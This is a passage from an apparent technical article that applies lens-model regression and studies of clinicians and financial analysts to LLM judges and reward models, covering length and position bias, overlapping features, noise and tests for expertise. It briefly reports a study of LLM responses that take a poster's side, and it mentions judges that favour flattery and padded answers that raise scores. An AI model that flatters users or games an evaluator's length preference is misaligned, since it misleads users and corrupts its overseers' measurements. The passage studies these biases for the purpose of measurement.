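They also found the problem in practice. They applied an existing method, which fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length and subtracts it, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed almost complete. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five models still gave longer answers higher scores,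 and in the four strongest the correlation had grown.

The same distinction matters when researchers check an evaluator against human ratings. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that overall agreement can be a poor guide to how well a judge picks the best of several answers. A judge's scores can correlate well overall just because it gives low scores to answers to hard questions.

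### Pairwise verdicts

Many LLM judges give a verdict between two answers and no scores. In that case, the researcher subtracts one answer's features from the other's and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(b_0 + b_1(\text{words}_A - \text{words}_B) + b_2(\text{lists}_A - \text{lists}_B)\big)$$

Anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out. If $A$ is always the answer the judge sees first, $b_0$ measures the judge's preference for the first position. That preference can be large. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Leaderboards add a strength for each competing model to this formula and rank the models by strength.

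The residual is now the verdict, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. If $b_1$ is 0.005 and $A$ is 200 words longer, with everything else equal, $A$'s predicted probability of winning is 73%. The residual is 0.27 if $A$ wins and −0.73 if it loses. It can't be zero, even for a judge that picks winners at random with exactly the formula's probabilities. The lens model equation also holds only approximately, because the residuals of a logistic regression are uncorrelated with the features but not necessarily with the predicted probabilities.

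A forced choice can also add noise. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers 50 times each and score every answer separately 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. If the judge can give scores, regressing score differences on feature differences keeps information that is lost in a verdict.

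### Features that overlap

Long answers tend to have more list items, partly because a very short answer has no room for them. Suppose word count and list count have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with each. Either feature alone explains $0.60^2$, or 36%, of the variance. Together they explain

$$\frac{0.60^2 + 0.60^2 - 2 \times 0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.80^2} = 0.40$$

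Length and list count together explain 40% of the variance in the scores. Length's own share is 36% if the researcher enters it first, but only 4% if she enters it after list count. The two features share the 32-point difference, and no regression on these data can divide it between them.

The separate weights can also change a lot from sample to sample. In the example they are equal, at 0.33 each. In another sample the correlations with the score might be slightly different, at 0.62 for length and 0.58 for lists. The weights would then be 0.43 for length and 0.23 for lists, although the joint share would still be 40%. A researcher might report from this sample that length affects the judge's score almost twice as much as lists do.

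The overlap between length and lists doesn't distort the split into proxy part and residual as long as the regression includes both features. It matters when someone wants to estimate how much of a score is due to length, or to remove only the effect of length. If the regression leaves out lists, subtracting the effect of length also removes much of the effect of lists.

Less obvious pairs of features can overlap too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight LLMs to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In data like these, a judge that favours flattery would also seem to favour shorter responses somewhat.

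### When length carries quality

A thorough answer is usually longer than a superficial one. One judge might add 0.4 to an answer's score for every useful point and ignore length. If a useful point takes about 40 words, that judge's scores will rise by 0.01 per word. A second judge might ignore content and add 0.01 per word. On ordinary answers, regressing score on length gives the same slope for both. The difference appears only when someone pads an answer. Adding 80 empty words raises the second judge's score by 0.8 and leaves the first judge's unchanged.

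Subtracting the effect of length from the first judge's scores removes most of the credit they give for thoroughness. The remaining credit is for making more points than usual in the same number of words, which is reasonable to reward but isn't the same as covering the subject.

Some evidence suggests that LLM judges' preference for long answers is partly of the first type. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 write ordinary, concise and detailed answers and then judge them against its ordinary ones. The detailed answers won more than half the time and the concise ones less than half. But when the researchers pasted an ordinary answer three times, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. So the judge didn't simply favor the longer answer, though three identical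 copies are easy to spot, and subtler padding might have worked.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a widely used length adjustment for a leaderboard. It treats length as an "undesirable" mediator, meaning a step through which a model's answers affect its win rate. This treatment is right when the extra length is padding, but not when it comes from a more thorough answer.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are held constant. By this definition, length usually isn't spurious, because it contributes to completeness. An answer's position in a pair is spurious if the researcher assigns it at random, and removing its effect loses no information about quality. Loading time is harder to classify because a delay doesn't make an answer better, but a slow model may have spent longer reasoning, so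 loading time could still predict quality. Arena acknowledges a similar uncertainty about its sentiment adjustment, since cheerful answers may also be better.

### Noise and stable residual

An LLM judge usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give the same answer a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. If each answer is scored only once, this noise can't be told apart from a consistent response to something the features miss. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

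Scoring the same items repeatedly separates noise from the stable residual. Suppose the listed features explain 64% of the variance in single scores, and 90% of the variance repeats across runs. The other 10% is noise. The features are the same on every run, so the 64% they explain is part of the repeatable 90%, and the remaining 26% is stable residual.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise and changes all the shares. In the table, the judge is assumed to be the judge of mathematics answers from the first worked example, whose residual had a validity of 0.32.

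| | One run | Average of 4 runs | Average of very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy part | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Stable residual | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Noise | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Validity of whole residual | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Averaging repeated runs of one judge makes the residual smaller and more valid, because it reduces noise that is unrelated to the examiner's grades. Averaging over several clinicians can also cancel some of their individual quirks, which rerunning one judge can't do.

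In Sunkavalli's data, excluding differences in how harsh judges were overall, about 9% of the variance was noise between runs and another 17% was stable disagreement between judges about particular essays. These shares depend partly on the essays. If the essays had been closer in quality, the same amount of noise would have been a larger share of the total.

The unexplained share of variance can fall even when the residual grows in absolute size. In *Error Parsing* (Hall and Oppenheimer, 2015), people estimated the value of used cars from either two or three facts about each car. A regression on those facts left 38% of the variance in the estimates unexplained with two facts and 28% with three. The average residual, however, rose from $1,530 to $3,217, although that increase could be due to chance. The residual is therefore worth reporting in points as well as in percent.

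A judge can consistently give the same wrong score. The judges in Sunkavalli's study were consistent, but their scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Zhu explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) that errors a judge repeats are statistically part of its stable response to an answer, so they can be found only by comparing its scores with correct labels.

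Researchers also partly choose what counts as noise. Zhu notes that rerunning a judge with the same prompt measures only the randomness of its word choice. Rewording the instructions may also change the score. When Yagubyan rephrased the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. A preference that depends on the wording therefore looks noisy only to a researcher who tries several prompts.

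### A fixed reward model has no noise to remove

A reward model computes one number from the text rather than writing a verdict word by word, and the same text gets the same number each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the listed features explain 64% of the variance in its scores, all of the remaining 36% is stable. It must come from a valid response to content, unlisted proxy features, nonlinear use of the listed ones, or errors that the model repeats whenever it scores the same answer.

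This doesn't make a reward model more accurate than a judge with some noise. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) compared LLM judges with sampling on and off, asking three open models whether summaries were faithful to their source texts. With sampling off, the models' accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, slightly below that of a typical single run with sampling on. A majority vote over three sampled runs reached 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%. Switching off sampling fixed each judge to one answer, so some errors that a vote would have corrected became permanent.

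A developer can't average such errors away by scoring the answer again. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that the effects of a fixed choice, such as which model to use, shrink only when researchers average over different options. For a reward model, that means averaging the scores of several separately trained models, which helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

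Camerer's main reason for discarding the residual is that human judges are inconsistent, and this reason does not apply to a fixed reward model. A regression can improve on such a model only if the residual is invalid or has too much weight in the score.

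## Studies of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) measured how much inconsistency worsened the judgements of a group of clinical psychologists, and how much the psychologists knew that a regression missed. In his data the inconsistency mattered more, but not after he averaged the psychologists' judgements.

### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

The data came from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had collected the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire scored on 11 scales. The clinics had diagnosed about half the patients as psychotic, which roughly means out of touch with reality, and the others as neurotic, an older term for people with disorders such as severe anxiety. Meehl gave 29 clinical psychologists each patient's 11 scores and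 asked them to rate each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

Meehl had picked a task on which a regression ought to do badly. Clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scales, such as a high score on one together with a low score on another, and a weighted sum can't represent such patterns.

Goldberg fitted a regression, or "model of the judge", to each psychologist's ratings, using the 11 scales as features and ignoring the diagnoses. He then measured the validity of the ratings and of the model's predictions by correlating each with the diagnoses. The average validity was 0.28 for the ratings and 0.31 for the models. The model was more valid than the psychologist's own ratings for 25 of the 29 psychologists.

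The table gives Goldberg's figures for the typical psychologist (the mean of the 29 individual figures) and for the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings. The last row follows from the others, because the validity of the residual is $C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $R_s$ | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| $G$ | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| $C$ | 0.08 | 0.13 |
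| Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model (proxy part) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Validity of the residual | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The lens model equation shows where the typical model's advantage came from. The proxy part contributed $0.68 \times 0.46 \times 0.77 = 0.24$ to the validity of the ratings, and the residual contributed just under 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model loses the residual's contribution. But the residual made up about 41% of the variance in the ratings, and most of that was unrelated to the diagnosis. Without it, the proxy part reaches its full validity of 0.31, which is 0.07 more than it contributed to the ratings' validity and more than makes up for the 0.05 lost.

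Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Someone who is bored, tired or ill may rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, and this random error can only make the ratings less valid. A regression avoids this error because it gives the same profile the same rating every time.

A linear model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person even when the right answers aren't a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. The right answers came from a nonlinear rule. By the end of training, one person's judgements correlated with the right answers at 0.84, and a linear model of those judgements correlated with them at 0.89.

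A regression with 11 weights can also fit chance patterns in its sample, so Goldberg tested the models on new cases. He fitted each model on half of the profiles and compared it with its psychologist on the other half, then did the reverse. In this test, 86% of the models were again more valid than the psychologists they were fitted to. When he fitted them on a tenth of the profiles, or 86 patients, 72% were still more valid, and their average advantage fell only from 0.03 to 0.02. A user of this method would therefore need a clinician's ratings of fewer than a hundred patients, but no diagnoses.

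### What averaging did

Goldberg's result reversed when he averaged all 29 ratings of each patient. The averaged rating had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a regression fitted to it.

The residual's validity had risen from 0.07 to 0.12, and its share of the variance had fallen from two fifths to about one fifth. By the equation, either change alone would have left the averaged rating and its model almost equally valid.

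Averaging and modelling both remove noise. A model discards the whole residual, including the valid part. Averaging cancels only what differs between the psychologists, such as one person's bad day or another's fondness for a particular scale, and keeps anything they all respond to. After Goldberg averaged the judgments of 29 psychologists, little noise remained, so modelling the average with a regression mostly removed valid information.

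But averaging keeps shared mistakes too, and the figures suggest that the psychologists had many of these. If $n$ judges have equally valid residuals that correlate with one another at $\rho$ on average, averaging multiplies the residual's validity by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

If the 29 psychologists' residuals had had almost nothing in common, averaging them would have raised the validity about fivefold, to more than 0.3. Instead, $C$ rose by a factor of only 1.6, which implies a $\rho$ of about one third. This estimate is rough because Goldberg's figures are rounded averages, but it means that the psychologists departed from their linear models in similar ways. Nearly all of the averaged residual must have been shared, and it still correlated with the diagnosis at only 0.12. Averaging more psychologists of the same kind would hardly have helped.

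When there are several judges but no criterion, Goldberg's results favour averaging the judges over modelling one of them, since the averaged rating was more valid (0.35) than the typical model (0.31). He objected that averaging requires every clinician to judge every case, and suggested modelling the average as a compromise.

The best model of a single psychologist had a validity of 0.43, close to the 0.46 that the best possible weighting of the scales could reach. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that psychologist without the diagnoses. $R_s$ was unrelated to accuracy, and agreement with the group average didn't identify the best judge either. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse.

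### Patterns in the same 11 scores

The psychologists had no information about the patients except the 11 scores, so their valid residual must have come from using those scores in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, went back to the same profiles to find out how they did this.

Earlier work had made this look unpromising. Goldberg checked 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians commonly applied to the MMPI, and only one correlated significantly with the part of the diagnosis that the linear formula missed, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach instead looked for rules that described how the psychologists had rated the profiles. One used the "scatter" of the scales linked to psychosis, meaning how far apart a patient's scores on those scales were.

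Suppose one patient has middling scores for both mania and schizophrenia, and another has the same average but a very high score for mania and a low one for schizophrenia. The second patient is more likely to have been diagnosed with psychosis, because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for that diagnosis. Across the 861 profiles, this scatter between scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the part of the diagnosis that the best linear formula left unexplained. Among the 29 psychologists, those who gave scatter more weight tended to have a higher $C$, with a correlation of 0.57.

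Adding scatter to the regression therefore moves some of the psychologists' valid residual into the proxy part, but the gain in validity is small. Ganzach fitted a formula on a separate set of patients, and its validity for Meehl's patients rose from 0.44 to 0.46 when it also included the scatter of the psychotic scales and the scatter of the neurotic scales.

Some of the proxy part's validity probably came from diagnosticians who had relied on the same scales as the psychologists. The clinics had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the patients and did not have them for 300. For the remaining 92, it is unknown. Goldberg reports results separately for seven groups of patients. The typical model's validity was 0.13 to 0.25 in the three groups whose clinics hadn't seen the results, and 0.25 to 0.48 in the three whose clinics had. The clinics may also have differed in other ways that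 affected these figures.

In one of the groups without this problem, which had 181 patients, the residual was more valid than the proxy part. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.20 and the typical model only 0.13. $C$ was 0.19, which puts the validity of the residual at about 0.16. These were the same 29 psychologists working from the same 11 scales, so which part was more valid depended on the patients.

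### Clinicians who matched or beat their models

Other studies have found clinicians who did at least as well as their models. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists several, including three pathologists whom Einhorn studied in 1972. The pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded nine features of each slide and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived.

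*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives the correlation between the pathologists' ratings and survival as −0.001. The difference in validity between model and pathologist was −0.01, so the pathologists' models also had almost no validity.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that the features the pathologists coded from the slides predicted survival when Einhorn put them into a regression. So $R_e$ was above zero, and the proxy part of the ratings failed because $G$ was close to zero. The pathologists had combined useful features in proportions unrelated to survival. Dawes thinks experts are typically much better at knowing what to look for than at combining it. The pathologists were judging severity, though, and how severe a disease looks under a microscope isn't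 quite the same as how long the patient will live.

The judges had a more genuine success in Grebstein's inkblot study, the one with three levels of training that Hammond and his colleagues reanalysed. Ten clinicians and five students estimated the IQ of 30 patients from psychograms, summaries of each patient's scores on the test. The models, which used ten of these scores, were less valid than the judges by 0.17 and 0.14 for the two groups of clinicians and by 0.19 for the students. These are the three largest deficits in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list of 52 tasks. Where the deficit was 0.17, the residual must have contributed at least that much to the validity of the judgements.

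Differences in the material don't easily explain such cases, because Einhorn's and Grebstein's results are almost the opposite of what that explanation predicts. Einhorn's pathologists were the only medical judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list who had real slides, and their residual added practically nothing. Grebstein's judges had only summary sheets, yet their residual added a lot. Other evidence does favor the explanation. A pathologist looking at a slide sees far more than nine numbers, and in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, $C$ averaged 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves and 0.03 otherwise.

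Omitted cues are a more likely explanation for Grebstein's result. If the psychograms listed more than the ten scores in the regression, the judges could have used the additional scores. They could also have used the ten scores nonlinearly, as Meehl's psychologists did with the MMPI.

There is some independent evidence that clinicians can get more out of a psychogram than a formula does. In *Predicting intelligence from the Rorschach*, Armitage, Greenberg and colleagues failed to get useful estimates of IQ from the test's scores by statistical methods. Clinicians who had only the psychograms tended to be somewhat more accurate, and clinicians who read the full records were fairly accurate. Reading what the patients had said also helped Hammond's psychologists.

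Still, 30 patients are very few for a regression with ten features. In a sample that small, ten features unrelated to IQ would on average explain about a third of the variance in IQ. All fifteen judges also rated the same 30 patients, so the three deficits aren't independent findings. On a larger inkblot task in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, with 78 patients and 19 cues, the model's validity was 0.05 higher than the clinicians'.

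### ExpertTest

A high $C$ can mean that a judge knows something that isn't among the features, or only that the judge uses the features in a nonlinear way. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces ExpertTest, a method that distinguishes these two explanations by comparing cases with the same features. Any formula based on those features, however complicated, must give two such cases the same score, so an expert who can tell them apart is using other information.

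Two emergency patients might have the same blood pressure, pulse and blood test results. The physician admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. A single pair could be luck, but if swapping does harm in pair after pair, the physicians must have had some way to tell the patients apart.

The full procedure starts with a list of features and a measure of error, such as the share of decisions that turned out wrong. The researcher pairs up patients whose features are identical or as close as possible. She then tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the two decisions if it lands heads, and recalculates the error. She repeats this many times, say 1,000, with new tosses each time. If the decisions contain no information about the outcome beyond the features, the real error should be equally likely to rank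 anywhere among the 1,000 others. The p-value is the share of swapped versions with an error at least as low as the real one, and if it is very small, chance is a poor explanation for the real result.

The paired patients need to be very similar. If one has slightly worse blood results, a physician may admit that patient for that reason alone, and the test could count ordinary use of a listed feature as extra knowledge. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often this causes a false alarm. The limit gets weaker as the paired patients become less alike, and the problem disappears when they are identical.

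Alur and colleagues tried the method on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. The researchers used the formula's nine inputs as the features. They counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within that time.

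By this standard, simple rules based on the score were more accurate than the physicians.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Yet the physicians passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the decisions would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. In the other 956, it would have made no difference, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had been guessing between patients with identical features, about 22 pairs would have gone each way, and the chance of at least 42 of the 44 favoring their actual decisions would have been less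 than one in ten billion.

The result is strong evidence that the extra information exists, but it doesn't show that there is a lot of it. Guessing would have ordered 22 of the 44 pairs correctly, and the physicians ordered 42 correctly. Each of the 20 additional pairs means two more correct decisions, so the physicians' knowledge added 40 correct decisions among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points of accuracy.

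The study doesn't show what the physicians knew. Alur and colleagues mention that they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include this, and it may not be in the patient's records, but a physician can ask. If the physicians did use this information, a formula with blood thinners as a tenth feature could capture some of what they added, since the result rules out only formulas that use the original nine.

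Another problem is that admission can affect the outcome. For example, a patient who is already in hospital may be more likely to have an urgent procedure, which would make the decision to admit look better than it was. Alur and colleagues' method assumes there is no such effect. They think the risk is smaller here because a specialist, and usually not the emergency physician, decided on these procedures.

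### Less accurate but still informative

Physicians who made more mistakes than a formula could still improve on it. One reason this is possible is that most of their mistakes came from their low threshold for admitting patients. Sending home someone who is about to bleed heavily is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, so the physicians admitted nearly everyone. Their number of mistakes is therefore a poor measure of how well they could tell patients apart.

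An expert can also know something the formula doesn't and combine it badly with everything else. Suppose the best formula for a given set of features has a validity of 0.60. An expert's judgements have an $R_s$ of 0.50, a proxy part with a validity of 0.36 and a residual with a validity of 0.28. (These numbers are invented.) The expert's overall validity is

$$0.50 \times 0.36 + 0.87 \times 0.28 = 0.42$$

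which is well below the formula's. But the residual is uncorrelated with the formula's predictions, so the best combination of the two has a validity of $\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.28^2} = 0.66$. Here it would be a mistake to replace the expert with the formula, and a worse one to let the expert overrule it.

Goldberg's psychologists were in this position too, but their residual would have added much less. Combining the best weighting of the 11 scales with the residual of all 29 psychologists would have raised the validity from 0.46 to about 0.47. But ExpertTest should find nothing in their ratings, because they had only the 11 scores and couldn't have told two patients with identical profiles apart except by luck. Their $C$ was above zero because of patterns in the scores that a formula can learn.

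### Applying the test to an AI evaluator

For an AI evaluator, answers replace patients and scores replace decisions. The researcher pairs answers to the same prompt that have the same, or nearly the same, number of words, list items and bold phrases. She then swaps the scores within each pair and checks whether the swapped scores predict correctness less well than the originals.

Only pairs with one right and one wrong answer tell us about correctness. Suppose there are 200 such pairs, and the evaluator scores the right answer higher in 130. If the scores reflected only the listed features, we would expect about 100, and 130 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The residual would then contain some valid information, however the evaluator's scores vary with length.

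AI evaluators are easier to study than clinicians in some ways. A developer can have a model write hundreds of answers to one prompt until enough of them match, while a hospital has to take the patients who arrive. An evaluator's score also can't change whether an answer is correct. But if people supply the criterion, they shouldn't see the evaluator's scores first, or the criterion will have the same flaw as the diagnoses from clinics that had seen the MMPI.

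Alur and colleagues warn that their matching method doesn't scale well to many features. With thousands of words and phrases as features, hardly any two answers would be alike enough to match. For such cases, they suggest training one model to predict the outcome from the features alone and another from the features plus the expert's judgement, then comparing how well the two predict new cases.

An evaluator can also pass the test by following an unlisted proxy feature, such as a confident tone, if right answers in the sample tend to have it. The researcher can match the answers on that feature too, but only if she has thought of it.

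## Studies of financial analysts and meta-analyses across professions

Financial forecasts are easier to check than psychiatric diagnoses, because share prices and bankruptcies are on record. Researchers have repeated Goldberg's comparison of judges with models of those judges, using security analysts, business students and bank lenders. In most of these studies, the model was slightly more accurate than the judge.

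### Two stockbrokers

Analysts often say they interpret facts in combination. A price change, for example, is supposed to mean little unless you know how many shares were traded. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, measured how much two young stockbrokers did this. One of them named 11 factors he needed to judge a share, including the dividend yield and the trends in earnings and trading volume. Slovic reduced each factor to two values, such as high and low. This gives 2,048 possible companies, so he picked a balanced set of 128 that let him separate the effects of single factors from those of pairs. Both brokers rated all 128 on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it.

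The first broker had recruited the second because he thought they chose shares similarly, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32.

Single factors explained about 72% of the variance in the first broker's ratings and 80% in the second's, which puts $R_s$ at roughly 0.85 and 0.89. Combinations of factors explained another 7% and 5%. For example, the first broker liked rising volume when the price was rising, because it meant many people were buying, but disliked it when the price was falling, because it meant everyone was selling. The second broker's ratings followed almost the same rule. In a linear regression, such combinations end up in the residual, and they made up about a quarter of it for both brokers. The rest may have been noise or more complicated rules, and with one rating per company Slovic couldn't tell which.

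Slovic thought that shares of variance understate the importance of the combinations. Measured by how many points they moved the average rating, the combinations made up 27% and 19% of all the effects. His objection is reasonable, because each part of a score enters the lens model equation through its standard deviation, which is the square root of its share of the variance. Combinations with 7% of the variance could in principle contribute up to 0.26 to a broker's validity. We don't know whether they contributed anything, because the companies were invented and had no later share prices to compare with the ratings.

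Five of the 11 factors had no significant effect of their own on the first broker's ratings, although he had chosen them all. Four of those five did affect his ratings in combination with other factors. A researcher who tests an LLM judge's features only one at a time could wrongly dismiss features that matter only in combination.

### Predicting returns and bankruptcies

Other researchers used real companies, so they could compare the predictions of judges and models with actual outcomes. Wright had business students estimate the price changes of 50 shares. Ebert and Kruse, and later Mear and Firth, studied securities analysts who estimated future returns. Libby asked bank loan officers which firms would go bankrupt, and Goldberg reanalysed his data. The table combines figures from Kaufmann and Wittmann and from Kaufmann and colleagues. The gain is the model's validity minus the judge's.

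| Study | Judges | Cases | Cues | Judges' validity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 47 students | 50 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Ebert and Kruse | 5 analysts | 35 | 22 | not given | 0.06 |
| Mear and Firth | 38 analysts | 30 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Goldberg, with Libby's data | 43 loan officers | 60 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

These gains are small. If judgements and returns jointly follow a normal distribution, Mear and Firth's analysts would rank a random pair of shares in the right order 54% of the time, and their models 55%. Wright's students would do so 57% of the time, and their models 59%.

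Ebert and Kruse's gain is also uncertain, because a regression with 22 cues and only 35 shares can easily overfit. Even 22 unrelated cues would explain about 65% of the variance on average.

Across the ten business tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, models of the judges were on average 0.02 more valid than the judges themselves. The judges beat their models in two tasks. The models were less valid by 0.08 when insurance managers predicted which salesmen would succeed, and by 0.07 when psychology students forecast sales. The students' own forecasts correlated 0.98 with actual sales, so a model could hardly have improved on them.

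### Libby, Goldberg and the skewed ratios

Dawes describes the dispute over Libby's study of loan officers, which also appeared at first to be an exception. Libby recruited 16 officers from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large banks in Philadelphia. They asked for five financial ratios and used them to judge which of 60 firms would fail within three years. Half of the firms did. On average, the officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, and their models 72%. The difference was statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby concluded that replacing the judge with a model had failed in this case, perhaps because his judges were highly skilled.

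Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, with most firms close together and a few far above the rest. Suppose a firm with assets worth twice its debts is much safer than one with equal amounts, but a firm with assets worth ten times its debts is hardly safer than one with nine times. A linear model gives both differences the same weight, so when a loan officer sensibly gives more weight to the first, part of that good judgement ends up in the residual. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make them closer to a normal distribution and fitted the models again. This time, 72% of the models beat the officers they were modelling.

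Both analyses used the same officers' judgements, but rescaling the cues moved a valid part of those judgements from the residual into the proxy part. Word counts can be skewed in the same way when most answers are fairly short and a few run to thousands of words. A researcher who finds a valid residual in an AI evaluator's scores should therefore replace word count with its logarithm and check that the residual is still valid.

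Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the 60 firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 officers did better. The 80% figure may overstate the ratio's accuracy because Dawes chose it after the outcomes were known, but other researchers' linear formulas had reached about 78% when tested on new firms.

### The residual as intuition

A company with good sales records can fit a formula directly to past results, so it doesn't need a model of its managers. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations and counted as a manager's intuition whatever part of the forecast the formula's variables couldn't account for. Camerer's rule would discard that residual as mostly inconsistency. Blattberg and Hoch tested whether it improved the formula's forecasts, as it might if, say, a manager had heard that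 a competitor was about to cut its prices.

The combination of formula and manager beat either alone in all five situations. On average it explained 0.09 more of the variance in the outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement, which implies that the share rose from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Where the formula was the better of the two, an uncorrelated residual would need a validity of 0.30 to add 0.09. The typical psychologist's residual in Goldberg's study had a validity of 0.07.

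Blattberg and Hoch also assessed the simple rule of giving the model and the manager equal weight. This halves the weight of the manager's residual, including any noise in it, and brings the proxy part closer to the formula. For example, the invented expert had a validity of 0.42, and the best combination with a formula of validity 0.60 reached 0.66. A plain average of the two, after putting them on the same scale, has a validity of 0.63. That is about half of the possible improvement over the formula alone, and it doesn't require estimating how good the expert's residual is.

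Economists do something similar when they adjust a macroeconomic model's output by hand. *Man vs. Model* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares adjusted forecasts with the same models' mechanical forecasts. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with important exceptions, but they tended to be too large. Shrinking such adjustments is better than dropping them, just as the judge of mathematics answers did best with a smaller effect of length rather than none.

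### 259 task environments

Karelaia and Hogarth pooled the results of 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 task environments, each a set of cases judged under particular conditions, and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, $G$ was 0.81, $R_s$ was 0.80, $R_e$ was 0.79 and $C$ was 0.05. The judges had a mean validity of 0.55, and their models had a mean validity of 0.64. Assuming normality as before, the models would rank 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 69% for the judges.

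These averages put the validity of the residual at only about 0.03. But 208 of the environments were laboratory experiments, and in many of those the residual had almost no chance of being valid. The experimenter typically sets the right answers by taking a weighted sum of the cues and adding a random number. That random number is the criterion's residual, and since nobody can know it, a judge's residual can correlate with it only by chance. Many of the experimental papers didn't report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. This is reasonable unless the experimenter used a nonlinear formula, as Yntema and Torgerson did.

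$C$ was higher for experts, for judges who had to find the cues themselves, and in field studies. The gain from using a model was smaller in all three cases.

| | Environments | Mean $C$ | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Cues given | 211 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Cues found by the judge | 40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
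| Laboratory | 208 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Field | 48 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The model's advantage almost disappeared for experts. Experts were not more accurate than novices overall, with a mean validity of 0.49 against 0.56, but their tasks were less predictable. The comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because experts and novices mostly judged different things. If researchers tend to give experts real cases and students artificial ones, some of the difference in $C$ comes from the cases.

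The average $C$ of 0.05 is therefore a poor guess for an AI evaluator. When an evaluator grades real answers, the criterion's residual includes real differences in quality, such as whether the arithmetic is right, as well as random noise.

### The 52 tasks without feedback

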